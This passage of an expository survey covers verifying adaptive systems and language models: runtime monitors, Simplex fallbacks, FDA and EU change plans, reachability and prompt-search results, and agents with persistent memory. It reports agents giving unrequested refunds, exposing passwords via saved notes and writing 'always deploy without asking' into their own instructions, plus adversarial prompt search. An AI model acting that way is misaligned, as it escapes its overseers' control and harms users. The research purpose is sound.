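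ENTRUST also keeps an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system meets its requirements. Before deployment, the argument has gaps where the run-time results belong. The controller fills these in after every reconfiguration, so an auditor can later see why the vehicle changed its sensors, and in supervised systems an operator can approve a major change first. Some of the evidence comes from tests that Calinescu and colleagues ran on the software that executes the controller. They also rely on the long track record of PRISM and UPPAAL. They ran their experiments on a simulated vehicle.

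### Monitoring while the requirements change

A monitor checks a system as it runs and reports when the system breaks a rule. It doesn't predict how a configuration will perform. If the rule changes during operation, the monitor has to change too, ideally without losing the information it has already collected.

Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, study this problem in a network of medical sensors worn by a patient. In each cycle, a central hub requests data. The thermometer must reply within two seconds, followed by the pulse sensor within two seconds. The monitor is a state machine with five states: no cycle in progress, cycle in progress, waiting for the thermometer, waiting for the pulse sensor, and error. Each message moves it to another state, and a missed deadline moves it to error.

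Suppose that medical staff add a glucose sensor just after the thermometer has replied. The usual approach is to delete the monitor and start a new one, but the new monitor would wait for the next cycle to begin and leave the current one unchecked. Carwehl and colleagues change the existing monitor instead:

1. A person decides how the requirement has changed, and the software selects a matching pattern, such as "add a reply to the end of the chain".
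2. The software places the change in the same queue as the sensor messages, so the monitor processes all earlier messages under the old rule.
3. When the monitor reaches the change, it gains a state for waiting for the glucose sensor. It stays in its current state, so it still knows that the thermometer has replied.
4. The monitor resets its timers and continues.

If a change removes the monitor's current state, for example because the patient no longer needs the thermometer, the monitor moves on to waiting for the next sensor.

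Carwehl and colleagues tested this on an Arduino Mega, a hobbyist circuit board with 8 kilobytes of working memory. Over ten runs of 3,000 changes each, adapting a monitor took 1.01 milliseconds on average, while replacing it took 5.11. The 4 milliseconds saved hardly matter when the deadlines are two seconds. The greater benefit is that an adapted monitor can go on checking the current cycle.

The monitors classified all 180 test runs correctly when the requirements were fixed. Carwehl and colleagues could not validate the monitors' verdicts this way after a requirement changed, because no reference set of correct answers exists for changing requirements. They tried the method on one system, with a single requirement that changed five times.

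One of those changes extended the deadline from two seconds to three, so a reply after 2.5 seconds, previously a violation, became acceptable. Anyone who can edit the requirements can stop a fault from being reported without repairing it, which is a good reason to control who has that access. Carwehl and colleagues leave decisions about such changes to a human and doubt that full automation would be desirable.

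A monitor observes only the run that takes place. In the small building, it would report the full alarm without a camera only after the camera had failed. It could never report a violation of stability as defined earlier, because a system that is still changing might settle later. For a monitor to check stability, engineers have to add a deadline, such as one cycle after the inputs stop changing.

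### A verified fallback for an unverified controller

When a monitor reports a collision, it is too late to prevent it. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, intervenes earlier. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which may be adaptive or learned and which nobody has verified;
- a simple fallback controller, which engineers have verified;
- a decision module, which determines whose commands reach the machine.

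The decision module relies on a recoverable region, a set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe. A machine can be safe at present and still be outside this region. For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away has not hit anything yet, but if it needs 10 metres to stop, no controller can prevent the collision.

Suppose the vehicle is at distance d from the wall, moves towards it at speed v, and can brake at a rate b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so the recoverable region consists of all states with

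d ≥ v²/(2b).

The decision module checks the state every τ seconds. Between two checks, the advanced controller might accelerate as hard as the motor allows, at a rate a. The decision module therefore leaves it in charge only if

d − (vτ + aτ²/2) ≥ (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The left side is the distance that would remain after the worst possible interval, and the right side is the distance the vehicle would then need to stop. With v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s², a = 3 m/s² and τ = 0.1 seconds, the fallback has to take over when the wall is less than about 11.6 metres away. That is about 1.6 metres more than the stopping distance at the current speed, to allow for whatever the advanced controller might do before the next check.

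The proof is by induction over the checks:

1. The vehicle starts in the recoverable region.
2. If the advanced controller stays in charge, the inequality ensures that the vehicle is still in the region at the next check.
3. If the fallback takes over, the vehicle brakes. The distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the vehicle again stays in the region.

The vehicle therefore never hits the wall, whatever commands the advanced controller sends. The proof over-approximates that controller by allowing it to do anything the motor permits.

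The proof establishes nothing about the advanced controller itself, such as whether its commands are sensible, whether its learning will ever settle, or whether it performs better than the fallback. The theorem would hold even for a controller that always accelerated towards the wall, because the fallback would stop the vehicle every time. The theorem also covers only the hazard that defines the region, so a vehicle that never hits the wall may still shake its passengers or fail to deliver its load.

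The guarantee also depends on the physical model, the sensors, the decision module and the brakes. If a wet floor reduced braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the vehicle would need 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and a fallback that took over at 11.6 metres would be too late. Engineers can plan for weaker braking, but the fallback will then interrupt the advanced controller more often. The advanced controller must also be unable to delay the decision module or overwrite its memory.

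Simplex is hard to apply where no simple fallback exists. Braking is a clear fallback for a ground vehicle, but a software agent can't take back a message it has sent, so developers may have to restrict its actions beforehand. Other researchers apply a safety region to learning by restricting a model's weight updates to weights they have certified.

### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators face the same problem as the designers of the car platform, because they approve a product that its maker intends to change. In the United States, a company normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every few months would therefore have to make repeated submissions. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change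 control plan together with the device, and the company may then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in final form on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025), *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*. FDA's recommendations are not binding, but the exemption for changes that follow an authorised plan is law.

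A plan has three parts, which FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance explains in detail:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states whether software or people will carry them out, how often, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each hospital's device may adapt to local conditions. For automatic updates, FDA suggests boundaries that limit how far they can go.
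- **Modification protocol.** The company describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. A legal summary, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, adds that this covers the changes both individually and together.

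Suppose a company sells a program that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Its plan might allow retraining on new photographs and support for new camera models, as long as each version detects at least 95% of the melanomas in a test set. If a retrained version detects only 94%, the company can't release it under the plan. The plan also can't cover changing the program to detect a different disease, because planned changes must keep the device within its intended use.

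A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that doesn't follow the protocol, is likely to require a new submission. A change to the plan itself is generally likely to require one too. If a company departs from its plan, FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize the product or seek a court order against the company.

The law also limits how far devices can change from one generation to the next. Many companies obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its new device with the version that preceded those changes. It can use a changed version for this comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

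Regulators elsewhere are considering similar plans. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators can introduce them. Generative AI devices may need a different approach, and FDA is asking for comments on a way to regulate them based on their competency, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

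### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. The provider must describe the planned changes to the system and its performance at the time of the first conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The technical documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting those requirements as it changes. Changes described in this way don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment. An unplanned change does trigger one if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

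For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. This means that, unlike under the American plan, no outside body has to approve the planned changes in advance.

The Act came into force in August 2024. Under its original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

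Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers train before approval and then freeze. An applicant therefore can't use the paper to justify a model that keeps learning in flight. If a developer retrains the model on the ground, the new version is a change to the approved design and goes through the usual process for such changes. The concept paper is guidance for applicants and doesn't have the force of a regulation.

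### A boundary that rests on tests

A change plan and an enumerated reachable set both define limits before deployment, and anything outside those limits needs new work. But the reachable set contains the states themselves, whereas the plan lists kinds of change. Nobody can check the next version of the melanoma program in advance, because its weights won't be known until it is retrained, so the regulator approves the test that version will have to pass.

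A test on samples provides weaker evidence than a proof. If a program makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a program with that error rate has a 5% chance of passing all 300. A proven invariant holds for every sequence of inputs that the model allows, however rare. But the test runs the real program on real photographs, so it can reveal faults that are missing from a model, like the frozen camera in the small building.

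Frequent updates make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. If a company tests 20 unacceptable versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test photographs doesn't solve this, because developers learn from the results and may gradually fit the program to those photographs.

The acceptance criterion also determines whether small losses can add up. Suppose the rule allows each new version of the melanoma program to have a detection rate one percentage point lower than the previous version's. Ten updates could then lower the rate from 95% to 85%. A fixed minimum of 95% prevents this. It works like an inductive invariant, except that each step is justified by a test result instead of a proof.

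Planned changes can also interact, and their order may matter if each retraining starts from the previous weights. The number of possible sequences then grows quickly, as it does with the failures of aircraft computers. Five optional changes allow 326 sequences, including the one with no changes. FDA's advice to keep the list short limits this growth. The company can also test each version shortly before releasing it instead of testing all 326 in advance, much as the underwater vehicle checks its configurations only once it has the sensors' current rates.

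## Language models that change behaviour through context

The melanoma program changes only when its maker retrains it, whereas a language model can change its behaviour during a conversation. If a user types "reply only in French from now on", the model has in effect switched to another configuration. Only the context has changed, so anyone checking which behaviours are reachable has to treat the context as the system's state.

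### A Markov chain of texts

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks a token and adds it to the context. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that such a model is a Markov chain, the kind of model that the underwater vehicle uses for its sensors. The argument has three steps:

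1. The weights are fixed, so the probabilities of the next token depend only on the text in the window.
2. The old window and the new token together determine the new window. If the window was full, the oldest token drops out.
3. The probabilities of the next state therefore depend on the current state alone, which is what defines a Markov chain.

A language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens has one state for each possible text of one to K tokens. The total is T + T² + … + Tᴷ, which is on the order of Tᴷ. A vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states.

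Zekri and colleagues also built a model small enough that all its states can be listed. It has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three tokens, so it has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01 it can move to 010 or 011. From 011 it drops the first digit and moves to 110 or 111. The group trained a small network on a sequence of 40 digits and filled in the table of transition probabilities by prompting the network with every possible context. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, the same table would have about 10⁹⁶³² entries that could be nonzero, whereas the model was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of text.

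The six states with fewer than three tokens are transient, since the window never gets shorter. Once the window is full, the chain moves among the eight full windows for as long as it runs. It can get from any of these to any other, because the formula that turns the network's scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero. In a large model too, if the software may pick any token, the reachable set contains every text that fills the window, including those the developers would like to exclude. An invariant such as "the model never writes this sentence" is then false for every such model, however well its developers trained it.

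To make the question more useful, one can ask how probable a text is or restrict the choice of tokens. Under greedy decoding, for example, the software always picks the most probable token, so each context has exactly one successor and the reachable set depends on what users type.

Many systems have a setting, called the temperature, that controls how random the choice of each next token is. At a temperature of 2, the 14-state model needed about 30 steps to reach its long-run distribution, which does not depend on the starting text. At 1 it needed about 300 steps, and at 0.2 it had not reached that distribution after a million. The model could reach the same states at all three temperatures, but at 0.2 it would take extremely long to visit some of them.

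### Why the number of states is only part of the difficulty

As the hundred independent switches showed, the number of states alone doesn't determine whether they can all be checked. A window of 1,000 tokens, each one of 50,000 possibilities, has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts, far more than the 10²⁰ states that Burch and colleagues handled. But sixteen yes/no variables are enough to encode each token, so the whole window needs only 16,000. A decision diagram for "the context begins with this token" would need only 16 nodes.

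Model checking works on engineered systems because the switching rules have structure it can exploit. Each guard in the small building depends on only one or two signals, and an engineer can often delete most of the model before checking a property. Most language models are transformers, neural networks built around attention, which lets the calculation at each position use all the earlier positions. The next token may therefore depend on any token in the window, so the cone of influence contains the entire context. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the context, and Bryant proved that decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially.

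The bad states of a language model are also hard to define formally. "The alarm is full and the camera has failed" can be written as a short formula, but nobody has a formula for "this text would help someone make a weapon".

In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use a cruder, much smaller model that keeps only the most recent token, which reduces the number of states to the size of the vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-4. They use it to study how a language model can learn new words without forgetting old ones, and they say that the assumption doesn't hold in practice. It wouldn't work for verification because, to be an over-approximation, the small model would have to allow after each token every continuation that any context ending in that token allows, which would be almost everything.

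Programs with visible structure are easier to check, even if they work somewhat like transformers. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. One four-rule program checks whether the brackets in a text balance. It counts the opening brackets so far, counts the closing ones, checks whether the closing ones ever outnumber the opening ones, and accepts the text if they never do and the final totals are equal.

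The group translates these programs into Lustre, a cycle-based language for embedded systems, and feeds in one symbol per cycle. The model checker Kind2 can then prove that two programs accept the same inputs, or produce an input on which they differ. In one experiment, the group's software searched for simpler versions of 18 programs and used Kind2 to check that each was equivalent to the original. It succeeded within five minutes for 15 of them, with Kind2's part taking between 10 and 91 seconds.

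These C-RASP programs do tiny tasks, such as checking whether a text contains more a's than b's. C-RASP is meant as a readable stand-in for a transformer, but the existing translations start from idealised transformers. Nobody can yet turn a trained language model into a C-RASP program. Basic questions about C-RASP programs are also undecidable in general, so Kind2 is not guaranteed to finish.

### One transformer that can run any program

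A prompt can do more than select a style or a language. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, prove that a single transformer can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. The order of the claims matters:

There is a transformer Γ that can compute any computable function φ when given the right prompt π. The same prompt works for every input x, so Γ computes φ(x) when given π followed by x.

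The transformer is the same for all functions, and the prompt is the same for all inputs. The transformer can't have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has a finite number of weights. The proof builds it as follows:

1. Write the function as a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit has a certain value, or halt.
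2. Turn the program into a prompt. Each simple instruction becomes one token. A jump becomes a row of plus or minus signs that shows how far to go, so programs of any length need only the same 23 tokens.
3. Let the transformer write down every step that the machine would take. From this record it can work out its position on each tape and the digit there, and hence the next step.
4. When the program halts, let the transformer write the answer between two markers.

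The proof depends on the working text recorded in step 3, often called a chain of thought. Without this text, a transformer passes each input through the same fixed number of layers and can't repeat a calculation as often as a problem requires. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how to convert such a transformer into a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the input, which rules out many computations.

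No method can always predict whether this transformer will ever write a certain token, because a prompt can contain any program and such a method would also solve the halting problem. Fixing the weights doesn't limit the system to a known list of configurations, like the six variants of a component that a car's engineers might write, because the user can supply a new configuration as text.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that arithmetic is exact and that the working text can be as long as the computation requires. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine needs on the order of t·log t tokens. The theorem also assumes "hardmax" attention, which considers only the positions with the highest score, whereas real models spread their attention with the smoother softmax function. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a more recent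 proof that covers softmax. Qiu and colleagues also chose the weights by hand, so their theorem doesn't show that training produces a model with this ability.

The construction requires exact arithmetic, but only on the order of log(n + t) bits per number for an input of length n. In the proof, the attention scores that the transformer must distinguish may differ by as little as 1/L⁵, where L is the length of the whole text, so doubling the text's length requires about five more bits. A computer with a fixed number of bits can therefore follow the construction only up to some maximum length.

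### What a finite window changes

The two results so far are compatible because the transformer in the proof needs a window large enough to hold its whole record of earlier steps. It stores the contents of its tapes only in that record. If the record outgrows the window, the first steps drop out and the transformer can no longer reconstruct the tapes. A language model with a fixed window has finitely many states, so it can't compute every function and can run only programs whose records fit in the window. Ordinary computers also have finite memory, but that rarely helps anyone predict what a program will do.

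With a fixed context window and greedy decoding, a language model that receives no further input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier context and repeat itself forever. Reachability is then decidable by running the model until one of these happens. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a version of this for agents, which are language models that can run other programs. They limit the number of entries in the context, the size of each entry, and the running time of each program. Under all three limits, simulation can decide whether the agent ever issues a call to a program on a given list of dangerous ones.

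Removing any of the limits makes the question undecidable again. For example, if entries can be any size, an agent can store a counter and the description of a whole computation in one entry and update that entry at every step, so a short context no longer restricts the agent.

The list of dangerous programs is a weak point even when all the limits apply. No algorithm can decide in general whether an unfamiliar program does the same thing as a known dangerous one. A tool can compare the two programs' behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but a copy of the dangerous program that idles for that many steps first would pass the check. Franco and Gershenson accept that such a copy is harmless on a computer that stops it in time, but warn that it may be dangerous on another computer.

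A decidable problem can still be infeasible to solve. Franco and Gershenson classify the bounded problem as PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. For the window of 1,000 tokens, the memory is manageable, since a simulator only needs to store the current context and a counter with about 4,700 digits. But the run from a single starting text may take up to 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ steps before it repeats.

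### How hard exact verification is

Verifying a transformer can be hard even without a conversation. Consider a spam filter that reads a message once and either accepts or rejects it. To verify that it never accepts a message with a certain feature, one must determine whether any message with that feature would be accepted. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied the simplest form of this question, which is whether a transformer accepts any input at all. If that is hard to answer, more detailed properties are at least as hard to verify. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, answered the same question for a simpler type of attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other.

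| Transformer and inputs | Difficulty | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax attention, inputs of any length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Inputs of at most n tokens | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how one writes n | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits per value, inputs of any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Attention to one position at a time, inputs of any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

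All known methods for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time, and EXPSPACE-complete ones need exponential memory. The second row has two answers because complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the input, which depends on how the token limit is written. A limit of 1,000 tokens takes ten digits in binary but 1,000 strokes in unary, so the same amount of work is smaller relative to the unary input.

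Bergsträßer and colleagues use a binary counter to explain how a small transformer can have behaviour that is hard to find by testing. For example, a transformer might accept a text only if it consists of 16 blocks, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111. It only has to check that each block's number is one more than the previous one, so it doesn't need to store the whole text. With n digits instead of four, the transformer grows modestly, but the shortest text it accepts has 2ⁿ blocks. A more elaborate version stacks such rows on top of each other and increases the length of the shortest accepted text to at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Someone who tried every input of reasonable length would conclude that the transformer rejects everything.

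A model with a fixed window can't take an input that long, so the row with at most n tokens is the most relevant to deployed models. This case is NP-complete, but useful tools are still possible. Verifying simpler neural networks with a fixed number of inputs is also NP-complete, and Jiang and colleagues note that researchers hold a yearly competition for tools that do it.

Bergsträßer and colleagues judge that transformers remain largely out of reach of verification tools. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few works on verifying transformers, including two on robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. The methods that Sälzer and colleagues reviewed are also incomplete, so they may fail to confirm a true property.

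### Searching for prompts

When researchers can't calculate the reachable set, they can still try to estimate it by experiment. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) were the first to describe chatbots in terms of control theory, which studies how inputs steer a machine. They argued that a skilled adversary could steer a bot to any meaningful state, and that designers could add safeguards to keep it away from bad regions, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

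In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a language model continue it with a chosen token. When the chosen token was the one that came next in the original text, they found such a prompt in over 97% of cases. When it was drawn evenly from the model's full ranking of tokens by likelihood, they found one in 46% of cases for the model Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

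Each prompt found by a search of this kind proves that an output is reachable, so the search gives a lower bound on the reachable set. A failed search does not show that an output is unreachable, because a better search might find a prompt that works. Verification needs an upper bound. Bhargava and colleagues prove one for a single attention layer by showing that k prompt tokens cannot reach outputs that are too far from what the passage alone would produce, but their result does not give a bound for a whole model.

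### GenCtrl: estimating what a model can reach

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit for language and image models published in January 2026, make the problem smaller by measuring a property of the output and ignoring the rest. A dialogue begins with an initial text x₀. At each turn, the user supplies an input u, the model produces an output x, and a function h turns this output into a measurement y = h(x), such as its length or how formal it is. The reachable set at turn t contains every measurement that some series of inputs can produce:

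R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U lead to yₜ = y}.

There are now N possible outcomes instead of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts. If the measurement is a category, such as toxic or not toxic, N is the number of categories. If it is a continuous score, the toolkit divides the range into N intervals and accepts a margin of error γ.

The toolkit treats the model as a black box. It draws inputs at random from a distribution that the experimenter chooses, runs the dialogue, and records the outcomes. Outcomes with a probability below a threshold p don't count. The remaining ones form the p-approximation of the reachable set. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the recorded outcomes include the whole p-approximation if the number of samples m satisfies

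m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

The second term has a short derivation. If an outcome has a probability of at least p, the chance that it never appears in m independent samples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such outcomes, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this bound to δ or less and solving for m gives the formula, which does not depend on the model's size, its design or the number of turns.

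With ten possible outcomes and a confidence of 95%, so N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Smallest probability covered (p) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 528 |
| 0.001 | 5,296 |
| 0.000001 | about 5.3 million |

Higher confidence requires few extra samples by comparison. At p = 0.01, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the number of samples only from 528 to 986.

A further theorem concerns what users can achieve from almost any starting point. The toolkit estimates the reachable set for k randomly chosen initial texts and keeps the outcomes that all these sets share. An outcome is α-controllable if at least a share 1 − α of initial texts can reach it. To keep the weight of wrongly included outcomes below ε, with a confidence parameter δ_C, one needs

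k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α).

For α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the experiment needs 57 initial texts. Each text needs its own set of samples, and the chances of error add up across all 57, so each estimate has to be more reliable than 95%. With 986 samples per text, the experiment would take about 56,000 dialogues and have an overall confidence of about 92%.

This theorem fits questions about usefulness better than questions about safety. A harmful outcome reachable from 80% of initial texts is not in the controllable set for α = 0.1. A safety check has to cover every outcome reachable from any initial text, so it would combine the sets reachable from each text instead of keeping only what they share.

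### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score missed the requested level, the model received an automatic reply saying whether the story was too formal or too informal, with the requested and actual scores. The dialogue lasted up to five turns.

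With no examples in the prompt, none of the three models could cover the full range within five turns, and all of them tended to write too formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. For the first two models, one turn with examples achieved more than five turns of feedback without them, while SmolLM3-3B did better with the five turns of feedback.

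The feedback also did not bring the models steadily closer to the target. They often overshot, going from too formal to too informal. A model may therefore be able to produce every level of formality and still give the wrong one on request. Larger versions of Qwen covered more of the range, but when given no examples, even the version with 14 billion weights missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random.

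Other tasks gave very different results. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and texts of a given length. When the group asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind, the best model had a median error of about 3.5 objects. Image models did worse still at placing an object in a given corner. Performance on one task is evidently a poor predictor of performance on another, even for the same model.

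### Rare outcomes and deliberate inputs

Every outcome that the toolkit records as a category really occurred, so the estimate can't contain anything unreachable. With high confidence, it also contains everything with a probability of at least p. It lies between these two sets:

p-approximation ⊆ estimate ⊆ reachable set.

The estimate thus covers the likely outcomes but can miss unlikely ones, whereas a safety proof needs an over-approximation of all possible outcomes. Cheng and colleagues write that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with a probability of at least 1 − δ, but the theorem supports only the weaker claim that the target's probability is probably below p.

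How much this matters depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a company runs the 5.3 million samples and sees no harmful output. The test could still have missed a harmful output with a probability of one in two million, which would occur about five times a day across ten million daily conversations. A monitor or human reviewer might catch these cases, but the company couldn't claim that they never happen. The resulting bound on the probability of harmful output would also apply only to the turn tested, whereas an invariant covers every turn.

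The probability also depends on how the experimenter chose the inputs. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't carry over to another distribution of inputs, another set of initial texts or another way of measuring the output. Their formality experiment varied only the requested number within fixed templates, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a prompt such as "imitate a text message between teenagers". They checked by hand that some input could reach each end of the formality scale, so a gap in an estimated set can mean that the samples didn't include the right prompt.

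An attacker makes this gap as wide as possible by choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens. If only one produced a harmful output, uniform sampling would need more than 10⁴⁸ attempts to find it with reasonable confidence. Bhargava and colleagues routinely found prompts of this length that produced a target output, because their search used the model's own calculations to identify changes that would bring the output closer to the target. An attacker's first input can therefore be one that random testing would almost certainly miss.

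The proofs about the small building hold even if a burglar cuts the camera's cable at the worst moment. A company could get part of this protection by including inputs generated by an attacker's search method in its sample. The guarantee would then cover outcomes that this method produces with probability at least p, but a new method would need a new test.

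## Agents with persistent memory

A model's context normally ends with the conversation, so a model without persistent memory starts every session in the same state. With persistent memory, an event in March can change what an agent does in June.

To verify an agent with persistent memory, one has to count the memory as part of the agent's state. Let M be the memory, x a new request, and M(x) the stored items the agent retrieves for x. The model's response depends on both x and M(x). The session then updates M to M′, while the weights stay the same.

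### What survives the end of a session

The simplest memory an agent can store is a note, such as a customer's address. Notes can also record which actions worked. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, and which starts to offer refunds nobody asked for.

Other agents save whole procedures. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming assistant that writes a script to check whether a service is running and saves a note about the workflow. When the user asks for the check in a later session, the assistant follows its note and exposes passwords. No attacker is involved, and each step looks routine.

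An agent may also edit its own standing instructions, which means it can rewrite its own guards, in the terms used for the small building. On OpenClaw, a platform for agents that work on the user's computer, the memory consists of plain text files that the agent reads and writes directly. If the agent adds the line "always deploy without asking", that line can influence every later session that loads the file.

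### A fixed model with unlimited memory

A language model with a fixed window has finitely many states, but an external memory that can grow without bound removes this limit. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B can carry out any computation when given such a memory. The proof leaves the model's trained weights unchanged, whereas Qiu and colleagues had to choose their transformer's weights by hand to show that prompts can make it carry out any computation.

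The proof makes the model imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program written on its tape. This one has 15 internal states and a tape of 0s and 1s. The memory stores the tape, the current position on it, and a prompt for each state. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The surrounding software fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the digit at the current position.
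2. The model completes the prompt with instructions. In state A with a 0 on the tape, for example, it should write 0, move right and go to state B.
3. A simple text parser carries out these instructions in the memory.
4. The cycle repeats unless the next instruction is "halt".

Fifteen states and two digits make 30 cases, but one state ignores the digit, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and confirmed that the model answered each one correctly. The software used greedy decoding, so the model would always give the same answer to a given prompt. By induction, the system imitates the machine correctly for as long as it runs.

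These 29 checks cover infinitely many computations, but because of the halting problem, no general procedure can decide for every initial memory whether the system will reach "halt". If a programmer replaces "halt" with "delete the database", the same limit applies to deciding whether the system will delete the database.

The theorem requires unlimited memory. With a fixed amount of storage, the question becomes decidable in principle, but one gigabyte has about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion possible states. Schuurmans also found the model's behaviour brittle and could not get it to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably. The result therefore shows what a model could do with memory, but an ordinary assistant that stores a few addresses may be far more predictable. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later did without the external memory and the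 parsers that had weakened the first proof.

### Measuring safety as memory grows

Researchers can still test how an agent behaves after it has built up a particular memory, but counting its mistakes over time would be misleading. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on an Enron mailbox from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

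To isolate the effect of memory, the group used the following procedure:

1. Fill the memory with the first part of a long series of harmless interactions.
2. Freeze the memory and give the agent a fixed set of 40 test requests.
3. Give the same requests to the same model without memory.
4. Count a violation only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content comes from the memory.
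5. Repeat with 200 more interactions in the memory.

On simulated records from a medical practice and a university, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent material. The rate also rose when the group shuffled the interactions, so the increase depends mainly on how much the memory contains. The group's stress test used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so these rates don't show how often such failures occur in normal use. A random sample of requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

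A second experiment used 20 programming tasks on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. Each task included a saved workflow note that stayed the same while up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless memory accumulated around it. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords more often as the memory grew. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, a difference of only four tasks out of 20, so the exact rates are uncertain.

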